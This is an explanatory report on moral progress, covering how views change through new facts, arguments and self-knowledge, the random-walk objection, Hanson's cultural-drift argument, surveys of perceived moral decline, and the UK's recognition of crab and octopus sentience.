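# Moral progress as revision of views under new facts and self-knowledge: what it means and how it can be assessed

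## Moral views and the three ways they get revised

Moral progress is a change that makes moral views or practices better by some standard, which has to be stated. A moral view is a judgment or principle about what is right, wrong, good or bad, held by one person or by most of a society. The usual examples of moral progress are the abolition of chattel slavery, the end of foot-binding in China, votes for women, and the growing belief that people owe something to animals. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet were confident that humanity was improving, but world wars and colonial conquest made that confidence look naive. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Moral progress* that for much of the twentieth century, disbelief in moral progress was itself seen as a sign of progress. Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum revived the subject in the 1980s and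 1990s, and psychologists, biologists and sociologists have since begun to study it too.

The same questions come up on a much smaller scale when one person changes their mind about one thing. They learn a fact, think for longer, or find out why they held the opinion in the first place. Afterwards they judge differently, and they usually believe they judge better. It is harder than it looks to establish whether they are right, and it helps to begin with what supports a moral view.

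### What a verdict rests on

A man might think that the state should execute murderers because he believes that executions deter murder and that the state should do what saves innocent lives. The first belief is a factual premise, a non-moral belief on which his verdict depends. The second is a moral principle. If he becomes convinced that executions deter nobody, he loses his reason for the verdict, but his principle is unchanged. His neighbour also favours execution, but because she thinks murderers deserve to die, so evidence about deterrence gives her no reason to change her mind.

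The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses disputes over the death penalty as a stock example of moral disagreement that grows out of disagreement about non-moral facts. But facts alone never settle a moral question. The economist Pattanaik (2019) illustrates this with a comparison of two societies. Suppose that people in one are healthier, better educated, freer and more secure than people in the other. It does not follow that the first society is better in any respect unless we add that it is good for people to be healthy, educated, free and secure. This addition is a value judgment, but it is so widely accepted that nearly everyone forgets to state it.

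The political philosopher G. A. Cohen took this further. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, he argued that a fact can give someone a reason to accept a principle only if that person is already committed to a more fundamental principle that connects the two. Suppose someone says that people should keep their promises because broken promises leave others unable to plan their lives. That fact counts in favour of keeping promises only for somebody who thinks that people's ability to plan their lives matters. The reason for that principle may cite another fact, but if the chain of justification ends, it must end in a principle that does not rest on facts. Here, a basic principle means a moral view that its holder does not derive from another moral view plus facts.

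Two parties can therefore reach opposite moral verdicts while sharing the same basic principles. For example, some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it, but if their conditions of life differ enough, both verdicts might follow from shared principles. J. L. Mackie, who thought that there were no moral facts, noted this possibility but gave it little weight. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi gives him some support. Brandt found differences between the basic moral attitudes of the Hopi and those of white Americans that he could not trace to different beliefs about non-moral matters, though the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has since criticised the study. How much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts is still an open and largely empirical question.

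The division into verdict, factual premise and basic principle is a tool for analysis. Few people could write out their own morality in this form, and many could not say which of their opinions are basic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes human beliefs, values and habits of thought as a jumbled, interconnected mess. Only one of the three kinds of revision leaves that mess unchanged.

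### More facts, more arguments, more self-knowledge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed an aim for a very powerful AI system whose builders might be wrong about what is good. The system should aim at what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", with further conditions about agreement between people. A later encyclopedia entry, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, turns the idea into a theory of what "right" means and lists three ways to extend a person's present way of deciding: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing themselves better. Even if the theory is wrong, the list covers much of what happens when ordinary people revise a moral opinion.

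New knowledge is the easiest of the three to understand. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, and giving him box A because he asked for it would not help him. Carlsmith's example has more moral content. Alfred has a new puppy, Doggo, and wants it to be happy, but Doggo is in fact a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does. Nothing basic in his morality would have to change, because his mistake was about what Doggo is. He would still care about the happiness of creatures that can be happy, and that concern is why the discovery would matter to him.

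Carlsmith lists eight cases in which a person's present attitudes seem open to correction. He remarks that Alfred's is more or less the only straightforward instrumental mistake among them, that is, a failure to pick the right means to an end the person already has.

One of them is about Cindy, an average utilitarian. She thinks the best outcome is the one in which the average person is best off, and she tries to raise the average. If she learned more about what this theory implies, she would switch to the total view, on which the sum of well-being counts instead. Carlsmith does not spell out the implications, but a standard example starts with a world of two people in torment, each with a well-being of −10. Adding a third person in slightly milder torment, at −7, raises the average from −10 to −9. By Cindy's theory the world has improved, even though the only change is that one more person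 is suffering. The total falls from −20 to −27, so on the total view the world has become worse, as most people would say.

Cindy need not have believed anything false about the world before she met this argument. She had a principle and many judgments about particular cases, but had never compared them. Once she does, she has to revise either the principle or some of the judgments, and the argument alone does not determine which. She could keep the average view and conclude that her reaction to the third sufferer was an error. She could also notice that the total view has its own awkward consequence, since a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living can have more total wellbeing than a small, flourishing one. Carlsmith stipulates that she switches. An equally careful person might not, and it would be hard to name a fact this person had missed.

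Betty feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her passion came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice, and more generally to fit in with the people around her, she would reject it. Like Alfred, Betty learns a fact, but hers is about herself, not the cause. The cause may still be excellent, since many people have joined good causes because their friends had. She has lost a reason to treat the strength of her feeling as a sign that the cause deserves it, but on the face of it she has not gained a reason to think the cause unworthy.

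Yudkowsky's version of this case is easier because the person already holds a principle that rules out his motive. Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. But he also sincerely believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, so discovering his motive would give him a new fact to which he could apply that principle. Arbital gives a parallel example of a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. He would change his mind if he could read a printout of his emotions and see how much bitterness towards the wearers it contained. Carlsmith, in his short description of Betty, gives her no such principle and says only that she would reject her feelings if she learned where they came from.

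In practice the three sources mix. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a friend talks him out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations over time. That conversation would include facts about feuds and arguments about what follows from them, and the listener might well notice something about his own anger. Arbital also counts greater self-control as part of self-knowledge, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which.

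### What changes, and in whom

Alfred, Cindy and Betty all change what they think, but people who write about moral progress often mean changes in what people do or in how well their lives go. Beliefs, conduct and welfare can change separately, in almost any combination. Many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to defend, but most still buy its products, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* gives as an example of beliefs changing before conduct does. Conduct can also change without beliefs. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, considers the plant-based meats that manufacturers now design to taste like meat from animals. A customer who switches because the burger is just as good has changed their conduct, but may not have changed their opinion about animals. As for welfare, rates of murder and violence in Europe have fallen sharply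 since about 1450. Sauer and colleagues cite the suggestion that this happened largely because early modern states got better at keeping the peace, and not because people became much less inclined to kill one another.

Albersmeier starts from the idea that "ethical progress without practical change is hollow; practical change without ethical progress is disoriented", and then tests it. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, had treated progress in belief and progress in practices as separate achievements. She describes the first as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and the second as the expression of that grasp in behaviour or institutions. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, replies that beliefs and institutions change together, each affecting the other, mainly because of changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under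 which people make moral judgments. If she is right, a history of moral opinion that covers only insights and arguments will leave out most of the causes.

Writers disagree about whether moral progress belongs to individuals or societies. A lone vegan in a large society has changed her beliefs and her conduct, but the number of animals killed for food is probably the same as before. Because of cases like this, some writers reserve the term "moral progress" for societies. Ruth Macklin, in the 1970s, applied it only to institutions, practices, cultures and periods of history. Others, including Singer, think that a society progresses when enough of its members improve in belief or behaviour. Albersmeier works mainly with individuals, because it is easier to identify what a person believes and is responsible for than to do the same for a group. She allows, though, that a society might progress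 over generations even if no individual in it does. As older people die and younger people grow up with different opinions, the prevailing view changes although nobody has reconsidered anything. Such a change need not involve any of the three sources of revision.

How much of this counts as moral progress depends on which of two conceptions one adopts, which Sauer and colleagues call broad and narrow. On the broad conception, any morally desirable change is moral progress. On the narrow conception, only some desirable changes qualify. In the best-known narrow version, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell require that the change come about through the use or improvement of people's moral powers, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. If a tyrant dies of cancer and his subjects are better off, that is moral progress on the broad conception. Buchanan and Powell would not count it, since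 nobody exercised any moral capacity to bring it about. They do count better moral concepts, stronger moral motivation, and the dropping of norms that never had a good justification, among other changes. The concept of sexual harassment, for example, let people name and report a wrong that they had struggled to describe.

From here on, this report is about the moral beliefs of people and societies. Conduct and welfare matter as evidence of what people believe, and sometimes as a standard for judging whether a new belief is an improvement.

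The choice of a standard raises an old dispute in philosophy. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, and anti-realists deny this. A realist can say that a moral view improved when it came closer to the truth, but then has to explain how anyone could know that it did. An anti-realist who wants to speak of improvement needs some other measure.

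Either way, a person's approval of their new view is not enough to make the change an improvement. Arbital describes a hypothetical pill that makes whoever takes it believe that it is right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. Taking the pill would not make it right. Yet someone who had taken it might see their former scruples as a mistake, much as Cindy sees average utilitarianism, and might feel just as sure that their new view is better. An account of moral progress must therefore say what else makes a change of view an improvement.

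## Progress and drift

Crowds once watched cats burn alive for entertainment. Most people today find this appalling and see the change as progress. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky raises a difficulty through Subhan, a character from one of his earlier dialogues. Subhan's opponent cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as evidence that morality improves. Subhan answers that if you measure progress only by comparing the past with what you think now, even a random walk, in which chance sets the direction of every step, would look like inevitable progress.

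### Why any path seems to lead upwards

The objection's first premise is that we judge past moral views by how close they were to ours. Its second is that however moral views changed through history, they ended at ours, because "ours" just means the latest views. The distance from our views therefore has to reach zero today, and if our ancestors disagreed with us at all, it must have shrunk overall. We would find this whether people had been learning or their views had merely drifted, so it is no evidence that they were learning.

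This does not establish that moral views did change by chance. It only removes one reason for thinking that they didn't.

The shrinkage also tends to be smooth, which makes it more persuasive than it should be. To see why, suppose a culture has d separate values, each of which we can write as a number. At every time step each value moves up or down by a random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of s², independently of every other move. Between some past time t and the present T, each value takes T − t steps. The variances of independent steps add up, so the expected square of a value's total movement is s²·(T − t). The squared distance between two whole sets of values is the sum of the squared differences for each value, which gives

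expected squared distance from the present = d · s² · (T − t).

The square root of this is a typical distance. For a numerical example, we can borrow from *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines 26 values, A to Z, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3. We can assume that each value moves by about 0.05 per step for 100 steps, and ignore the limits at −1 and +1.

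| Step | Steps from the present | Typical distance from present values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 100 | 2.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.80 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 (present) | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 150 | 50 | 1.80 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.55 |

The culture seems to improve throughout, and faster as it nears the present. The last ten steps reduce the distance to the endpoint by 0.81, more than the first fifty steps do. The path would be jagged with a single value, but with 26 values the ups and downs largely cancel. About 95% of walks begin between 1.9 and 3.2 from where they end.

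In the lower half of the table, future values move away from ours at the same rate that past values approached them, because the difference between the values of two times depends only on the number of steps between them. Someone living at step 50 would find their ancestors at step 0 and us at step 100 equally misguided. Yudkowsky makes fun of the person who misses this and extends the chart of shrinking differences past today, concluding that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present".

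Yudkowsky considers one reply in defence of progress, that we do not all think our own morality is the best there could be. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns ours for how it treated them. But this only shows that he has some idea of what better views might be, and history need not be heading towards them.

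Another reply is to define progress by its content, say as people helping each other more. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would be like ants following each other around in a circle. We can sensibly ask whether more helping is always better, so we must already have a notion of "better" that differs from "more helping". Defining progress as the spread of democracy has the further problem that it does not explain how anyone came to value democracy when at one point nobody did. Yudkowsky therefore wants evidence that moral change has a direction and an account of how people come to hold an ideal they previously lacked.

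### Looking for a direction

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested counting reversals. In a random walk, a value reverses direction at about half of all steps, and real movement towards something should lower the count. However, the count is not very sensitive. Suppose a value moves up in 55 of every 100 steps and down in 45, always by the same amount. It will reverse at 49.5 per cent of its steps, which a historian could not distinguish from 50, although after 100 steps it will on average be ten steps higher than where it started.

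Schwitzgebel proposes looking at where values settle. He contrasts a Random Walk Theory with an Arc of History Theory, on which cultures tend to change for the better, slowly and with setbacks. Suppose the correct setting for value A is +0.8. If the Arc of History Theory is true, cultures that start near +0.8 should stay nearby or soon return, and a culture that starts at −0.6 should rise gradually, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls such values magnetic. If the Random Walk Theory is true, no value should be hard to leave, and a trend in one culture should be as likely as not to run the other way in another. Researchers would have to survey moral values across many cultures and over centuries, ideally millennia. They could then check, for example, whether societies that come to value democratic representation usually keep valuing it. Schwitzgebel only outlines this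 test, and says it would be difficult to do well.

Momentum could make random drift look like progress. An anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post described a random walk in which a value tends to keep moving in its current direction, and the tendency grows the longer it has moved that way. Chance sets the direction early on, and the path then looks purposeful. Schwitzgebel had allowed for some inertia of this kind. He would therefore rather compare cultures than follow a single one, since momentum alone should carry some cultures up and others down.

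But the comparison works only if the cultures are independent, and they rarely are. Conquerors impose their moral views, and migrants and traders spread theirs. If fifty countries hold a view because one powerful country held it first, their agreement is closer to one observation than to fifty.

Cultures can also change in the same direction because something other than moral insight influences them all. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with a theory called Capitalist Dominance, which holds that history has an arc, but not a moral one. Another commenter pointed out that large groups whose members cooperate tend to outcompete small ones. Loyalty would then widen from clan to tribe to nation to humanity, and people would come to see each earlier stage as small-minded, even if their moral understanding hadn't improved.

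The limits of the scale cause a smaller problem. A value at −0.9 has much more room to rise than to fall, so even a random walk will on average move it towards the middle. Researchers who saw extreme cultures become moderate might mistake this effect for a magnetic value at zero. To show that a value is magnetic, they would need to find cultures moving towards a point other than zero, or staying closer to a point than the limits alone could explain.

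If researchers dealt with all this and found a strong trend shared by many independent cultures, they could reject the random walk, but that is only the simplest model of drift. A change is drift if its causes have no tendency to improve moral views, and such causes can push views steadily in one direction.

### Wealth as a rival to learning

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the trend already exists and supports moral realism. *Testing Moral Progress*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes and criticises his argument. According to Huemer, attitudes to war, slavery, torture, democracy, women's suffrage and colonisation have all moved in a liberal direction over centuries and in nearly every country, too consistently for a random walk. He explains this by supposing that moral truths exist and people have some access to them, so societies slowly learn.

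Hanson replies that rational learning should not produce steady trends. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your estimate of something, you should raise the estimate today. A good reasoner's estimates should therefore move unpredictably, which makes them a random walk too.

A rational learner can't predict which way its own estimates will move, but a historian looking back may still see a trend in them. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and a learner with no idea of its bias starts by estimating the chance of heads at 0.5. If the learner updates correctly, the estimate will on average be 0.6 after one toss, 0.75 after ten and 0.79 after a hundred. Someone who knows the coin's bias would expect this rise, but the learner could not have predicted it. A trend visible in hindsight is therefore compatible with learning. Hanson's point has more force against a trend that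 people could predict at the time. If people in 1960 expected their grandchildren to be more liberal, and expected them to be right, they had a reason to become more liberal at once. But a society is not a single rational learner, and its average opinion can move slowly and predictably as one generation replaces another.

His other argument is harder to answer. National values vary along two main dimensions. Countries with higher average wealth score higher on one of them, countries move up it as they grow richer, and a country whose wealth jumps unusually also jumps on this scale. Hanson says that this dimension covers many of the changes on Huemer's list. He concludes that wealth causes the values, perhaps because people who no longer fear hunger and attack return to the easier-going ways of foragers. Since we need this explanation for much of the variation anyway, he suggests using it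 to explain all of it.

Wealth may change moral views by giving people the means to think better. Prosperous people can afford schools, and can spare some concern for strangers. But Hanson also says that within a country, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average than their neighbours. If each person's own wealth gave them the means to reflect, we would expect some difference between rich and poor neighbours. The benefit may instead come from living in a rich society, with its schools, newspapers and safe streets. We can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, so the cause of the trend is still in dispute, even though the trend is steady and nearly worldwide.

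### Changes that people have reasons to endorse

Holden Karnofsky urged readers of his blog to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Some raised the random-walk objection, replying that future people would judge them harshly in any case, just as we judge the past, and that these changes in moral views were only random. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers that he means changes the reader would consider progress, not whatever changes happen to come next. The reader might consider them progress because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason.

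Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his current choices if he had learned and reflected more. Similarly, he thinks taste in art is subjective, but that it still makes sense to speak of great art and to try to improve one's taste. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was an improvement and not just a change. He says he has nothing more to offer readers who are unmoved by that example.

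This removes the assumption that later means better. But it does not fully answer the objection, because readers use their present views to pick out the good changes. Somebody at step 50 of the random walk could also look back and endorse the steps that led there. Karnofsky's reference to better knowledge and reasoning answers the objection better, because we can sometimes check whether people changed their views because they learned something, without first deciding whether we like where they ended up.

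It also matters how a change came about because the same process can produce a good change once and a bad one later. Suppose that moral opinions spread mainly because they are pleasant to hold and sound good when spoken. This might have helped spread the acceptance of homosexuality, which Karnofsky and most of his readers welcome, but it could later spread a very harmful opinion that sounds just as good. Being right to welcome the first change would give us no reason to trust the second. Karnofsky can accept this, since he proposes to consult an imagined self who has done the right kind of reflecting, rather than whatever people believe in a hundred years. But he still needs to explain which kinds of reflecting are the right ones.

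### Hanson's case that modern morals are decaying

Hanson thinks the changes Karnofsky's readers welcome are part of something dangerous. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a driver, who can keep a car on the road only if its speed, the bends ahead and the driver's reaction time stay within certain ranges. Natural selection keeps cultures adapted to their surroundings, as people copy the habits of groups that thrive and groups with bad habits disappear. Similarly, this works only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them to keep up with how fast cultures and their environments change.

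Hanson says these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world then had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that went wrong. Since then a few hundred national cultures have absorbed them, and the elites of those nations have merged into something like one world culture. (Whether values are in fact converging needs separate evidence.) The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who change customs, and cultures almost never die. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, Hanson relies on a comparison with biology. He argues that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures, so a world with few cultures has lost the more important kind of evolution.

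Hanson limits this worry to norms that everyone in a culture has to share. He does not extend it to technology or business, where people can vary their methods one at a time and see what works. *Beware Moral Fashion* compares shared norms to clothes. People gain status by joining a new fashion early, but only where nobody can prove that the old way was better. Screws have few fashions because engineers agree on what makes a good one, but people lack that agreement about moral norms, so norms can have many.

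The essayist Paul Graham had earlier written about moral fashions and recommended looking for the opinions that one's own period forbids. Hanson reads Graham as treating each period as a fresh random sample from a limited range of views. If moral fashion works that way, two periods should differ by about the same amount whether ten years apart or a thousand, and we could correct our own errors by averaging over other times. Hanson believes moral fashion is closer to a random walk with no obvious limits. In that case, the differences grow with time, as in the formula above, and there is no fixed centre that averaging could estimate.

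A reader asked Hanson why he called moral change a random walk, since to that reader it looked like a walk towards utilitarianism. Hanson partly concedes this in his account, where he describes both random wandering and a predictable return to human nature, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility. Under Schwitzgebel's test, random wandering should scatter cultures that are independent of each other, whereas a return to human nature should move them all in the same direction and so look like an arc.

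The best reply to Hanson is that "adaptive" does not mean "good". By his own account, the peasant cultures of 1700 had adaptive morals because war and famine kept destroying the alternatives, and many of those cultures accepted serfdom, torture and the subjection of women. Even if such practices helped them survive, that is no argument for the practices. Hanson anticipates a similar objection and answers that people may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive, but lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve anything must want them to survive. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years or so, to dominate the world within a few centuries if present trends continue. This is a serious point about which values will last, but it doesn't settle which values are worth having, since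 someone who gives up their own prosperity to free a slave has not made a moral mistake.

Hanson's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion requires. He finds maladaptation most plausible in falling fertility, and is less sure of it in mental illness, drug addiction, legal complexity and overspending on education and medicine. Few of these are moral views, and only fertility directly affects whether a culture survives. He could still be right about the process. If societies no longer suffer for adopting bad moral norms, a norm's success is weak evidence of its quality, whatever standard we prefer.

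### Do people flatter their own age?

When pollsters ask whether people's morals are changing, majorities usually say they are getting worse. The random-walk objection can leave nearly the opposite impression, that people in every period think themselves better than their ancestors. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 such questions, put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of them, a majority said that morality had declined. The figure was 86 per cent for questions put to about 354,000 people in 59 other countries.

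Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked 387 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various times, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.27 for the present (2021), 4.96 for the year the participant turned twenty, and 5.13 for the year the participant was born. The averages for twenty and forty years before birth were 5.14 and 5.05, so in effect people think the decline began around when they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a replication with 533 participants that had the same result.

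Mastroianni and Gilbert believe this decline is an illusion. When pollsters ask people about their contemporaries, for example whether others treated them with respect yesterday, the answers hardly change over the years. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Mastroianni also told the magazine Nautilus that cooperation in experiments using economic games had risen by ten percentage points since 1956. He and Gilbert suggest the illusion arises because people hear mostly bad things about strangers today, while bad memories of the past fade faster than good ones. Consistent with this explanation, participants thought the people they knew personally had improved.

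In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander disputes the claim that nothing has declined. Most of the repeated surveys cover only about 2000 to 2015. One that goes back further shows the share of Americans who find others trustworthy falling from about 45 to 30 per cent over fifty years, yet the year of the survey explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers. Alexander was unsure whether he understood this statistic, but such a small figure is to be expected. Nearly all the variation in answers to a yes-or-no question is between people who answer in the same year, so even a steady fall of fifteen points explains less than 1 per cent. By the same arithmetic, answers could have changed by about nine points even if the year explains only 0.3 per cent of the variation.

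Alexander also suggests that people may be judging society by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, avoiding drugs and staying chaste until marriage. By those standards Americans did get worse, because they stopped trying to meet them. Each generation could then be correct that its society has declined by the standards of its childhood. This is the random-walk objection with the reference point moved from today to childhood. But the participants were rating kindness and honesty, not chastity. Also, if people simply gave lower ratings to years further from their childhood standards, their ratings of the years before their birth should fall the further back they go, and they barely do. Alexander could answer that people know little about those years.

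The surveys are compatible with Subhan's argument, because it is about standards, and judging standards differs from judging conduct. A person can believe that people behave worse than they used to and also that society now has better ideas about right and wrong. Mastroianni and Gilbert found signs of this combination. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59 per cent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 per cent said the same of gay people. Standards have changed on these subjects, and people tend to prefer the present.

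A recent experiment at least partly separated the two kinds of judgment. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to a language model and predicted its moral verdicts. Half used a model trained only on English texts from before 1930, and the rest used a current one. One question was whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support her. Before and after, participants rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and separately how well people lived up to those values.

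Participants initially thought that people a century ago had behaved better and cared more about being good than people today. After the conversation with the pre-1930 model, the average rating of how much people had valued goodness a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, which removed the perceived decline. The current model had little effect. Ratings of how well people a century ago had lived up to their values shifted in the same way, though the difference between the two groups was somewhat smaller. Neither group's ratings of people today changed significantly.

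Yakura and colleagues took their second measurement minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Participants also knew they were talking to a historical model, and the two models differed in size and style as well as in the age of their training texts. A model trained on surviving books and newspapers also can't represent the people of 1930, many of whom left nothing in print.

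How participants changed their minds fits Subhan's argument rather well. Many asked the old model about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where its answers were likely to differ from their own views, and afterwards participants gave lower ratings of how much people of its time had valued kindness. But a person in 1930 could have valued kindness as much as anyone does now and had different ideas about who was owed it. Participants may have learned something true about how people of that time regarded women and minorities. They may also have mistaken disagreement with their own views for a lack of goodness, and their ratings would look the same in either case.

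## Revision by new facts about the world

Public opinion might change as Alfred's feelings about his robot puppy would, because of a new fact and without any change of principle. A calculation with invented numbers shows how.

### How a verdict flips

Suppose a cook believes she should not harm another creature when the expected harm is greater than the burden of avoiding it. Boiling a crab alive does 10 units of harm if crabs can suffer and none if they can't. Stunning the crab first is a burden of 2 units, counting both money and trouble. If p is the probability that crabs can suffer, the expected harm is 10p. Under her principle, she should stun the crab when 10p > 2, or p > 0.2.

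At first she puts p at 0.1. The expected harm is 1, so she sees nothing wrong with boiling. Then she reads that injured crabs guard their wounds, and judges this behaviour four times as likely in an animal that suffers as in one that doesn't. Her odds that crabs suffer go from 1:9 to 4:9, so p rises to 4/13, or about 0.31. The expected harm is now 3.1, and she concludes that boiling crabs alive is wrong. Her principle and the two numbers she started with have not changed.

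The size of the change in her verdict is a poor measure of how much she learned. Moving from 0.19 to 0.21 would have reversed it, but the much larger move from 0.31 to 0.95 would leave it unchanged. She could also reverse it after learning something about stunning equipment and nothing about crabs.

| Cook | Harm if crabs can suffer | Cost of avoiding it | Boiling is wrong if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
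| The cook above | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Finds a cheaper stunner | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gives crabs' suffering less weight | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gives it very little weight | 1 | 2 | never |

Even if the last cook were certain that crabs suffer, he would go on boiling them, because he and the others disagree about how much that suffering matters.

### Crabs and octopuses in British law

The UK government faced a similar question about decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), and commissioned a review from the London School of Economics. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies and checked for eight signs of sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Some signs are anatomical, such as nerve cells that detect injury and brain regions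 that combine information. Others are behavioural, such as giving up a reward to avoid a threat or valuing a painkiller when hurt.

Birch and colleagues called the evidence very strong if they had high confidence in at least seven signs, strong for five and substantial for three. Octopuses reached seven, true crabs five, and lobsters and crayfish three. These grades are not probabilities, so the cook cannot take p from them. But her threshold is only 0.2, and it would be odd to accept that the evidence is strong and still put p below 0.2.

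In one experiment covered by the review, intense nerve activity continued for 30 to 150 seconds after the animals entered boiling water, so boiling may make them suffer for up to two and a half minutes.

For penaeid shrimps, the group that includes the king prawn, Birch and colleagues had high confidence in only one sign of sentience, largely because hardly anyone had studied these animals. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting all decapods. British law already protects every vertebrate on the basis of experiments on a few species, such as rats, and they thought it consistent to generalise across decapods in the same way.

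The government announced on 19 November 2021 that it would extend its animal sentience bill to both groups, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported. Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry* quotes the minister, Lord Goldsmith, as saying that the science was now clear "and therefore it is only right" to cover these animals. His conclusion depends on an unstated principle that lawmakers should consider the welfare of any animal that can feel pain. The bill already applied this principle to vertebrates.

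The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* accordingly counts cephalopods and decapods as animals. But it only sets up a committee to report on whether ministers take animals' welfare into account, and does not ban any way of killing animals.

The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, then argued that once the law recognised lobsters as sentient, existing rules made boiling them alive unlawful. Welsh regulations from 2014, for example, forbid causing an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering when killing it. In December 2025, the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance stating that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". According to Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*, the Welsh Government later took the same position. The rule about avoidable pain had not changed, but officials now accepted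 that it protected lobsters from boiling.

Practice has changed more slowly. Norway, New Zealand and Switzerland have banned live boiling, and two New York City politicians proposed a ban on 19 November 2026. But the UK government still had no firm date for ending the practice (Plant Based News, *NYC Lawmakers Propose Ban On Boiling Lobsters Alive*, 2026). A week later, 126 academics and professionals complained to ministers that the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, still did not cover crabs and octopuses. One of them, the philosopher Veit, published their letter in *Breaking News* (2026).

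Polls suggest that most people in Britain already held the principle. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80 per cent called it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they feel pain. If these respondents learned that crabs feel pain, their stated view would imply that boiling them alive is unacceptable. FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) reports that 65 per cent oppose live boiling, without the condition about pain. The two figures may come from different polls, so the difference between them may not represent people who share the principle but doubt that the animals feel pain.

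### Lewis's witches

If only the factual premise changed, people may not have made moral progress. C. S. Lewis argued in *Mere Christianity* (1952) that in a similar case nobody had. He says people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. If we really thought that some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill people, he expects we would agree that they deserved death. Likewise, he says, we wouldn't call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he stopped because he thought there were no mice in the house.

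Lewis is right that the man in his mousetrap example deserves no praise for kindness. But a change can be an improvement even if the person who made it deserves no credit. "This woman should hang" is a moral view, and people who gave it up replaced it with a better one, by the standard that nobody should kill the innocent. The change is therefore moral progress on the broad conception, but not on Buchanan and Powell's narrow one, because in Lewis's telling nobody used their moral powers to make it.

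The history is more complicated than his example. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit, published *Cautio Criminalis* in 1631. The book attacked the German witch trials without denying that witches existed. Spee argued that torture would make almost anyone confess, so the courts were burning innocent people. His argument was partly a factual claim about torture, but it could persuade only readers who thought a court should take great care before killing someone. Many people today also reject burning and torture as punishments for any crime. If they became convinced that witches existed, they would want trials and prisons, so their view reflects a change in moral principle as well as in factual belief.

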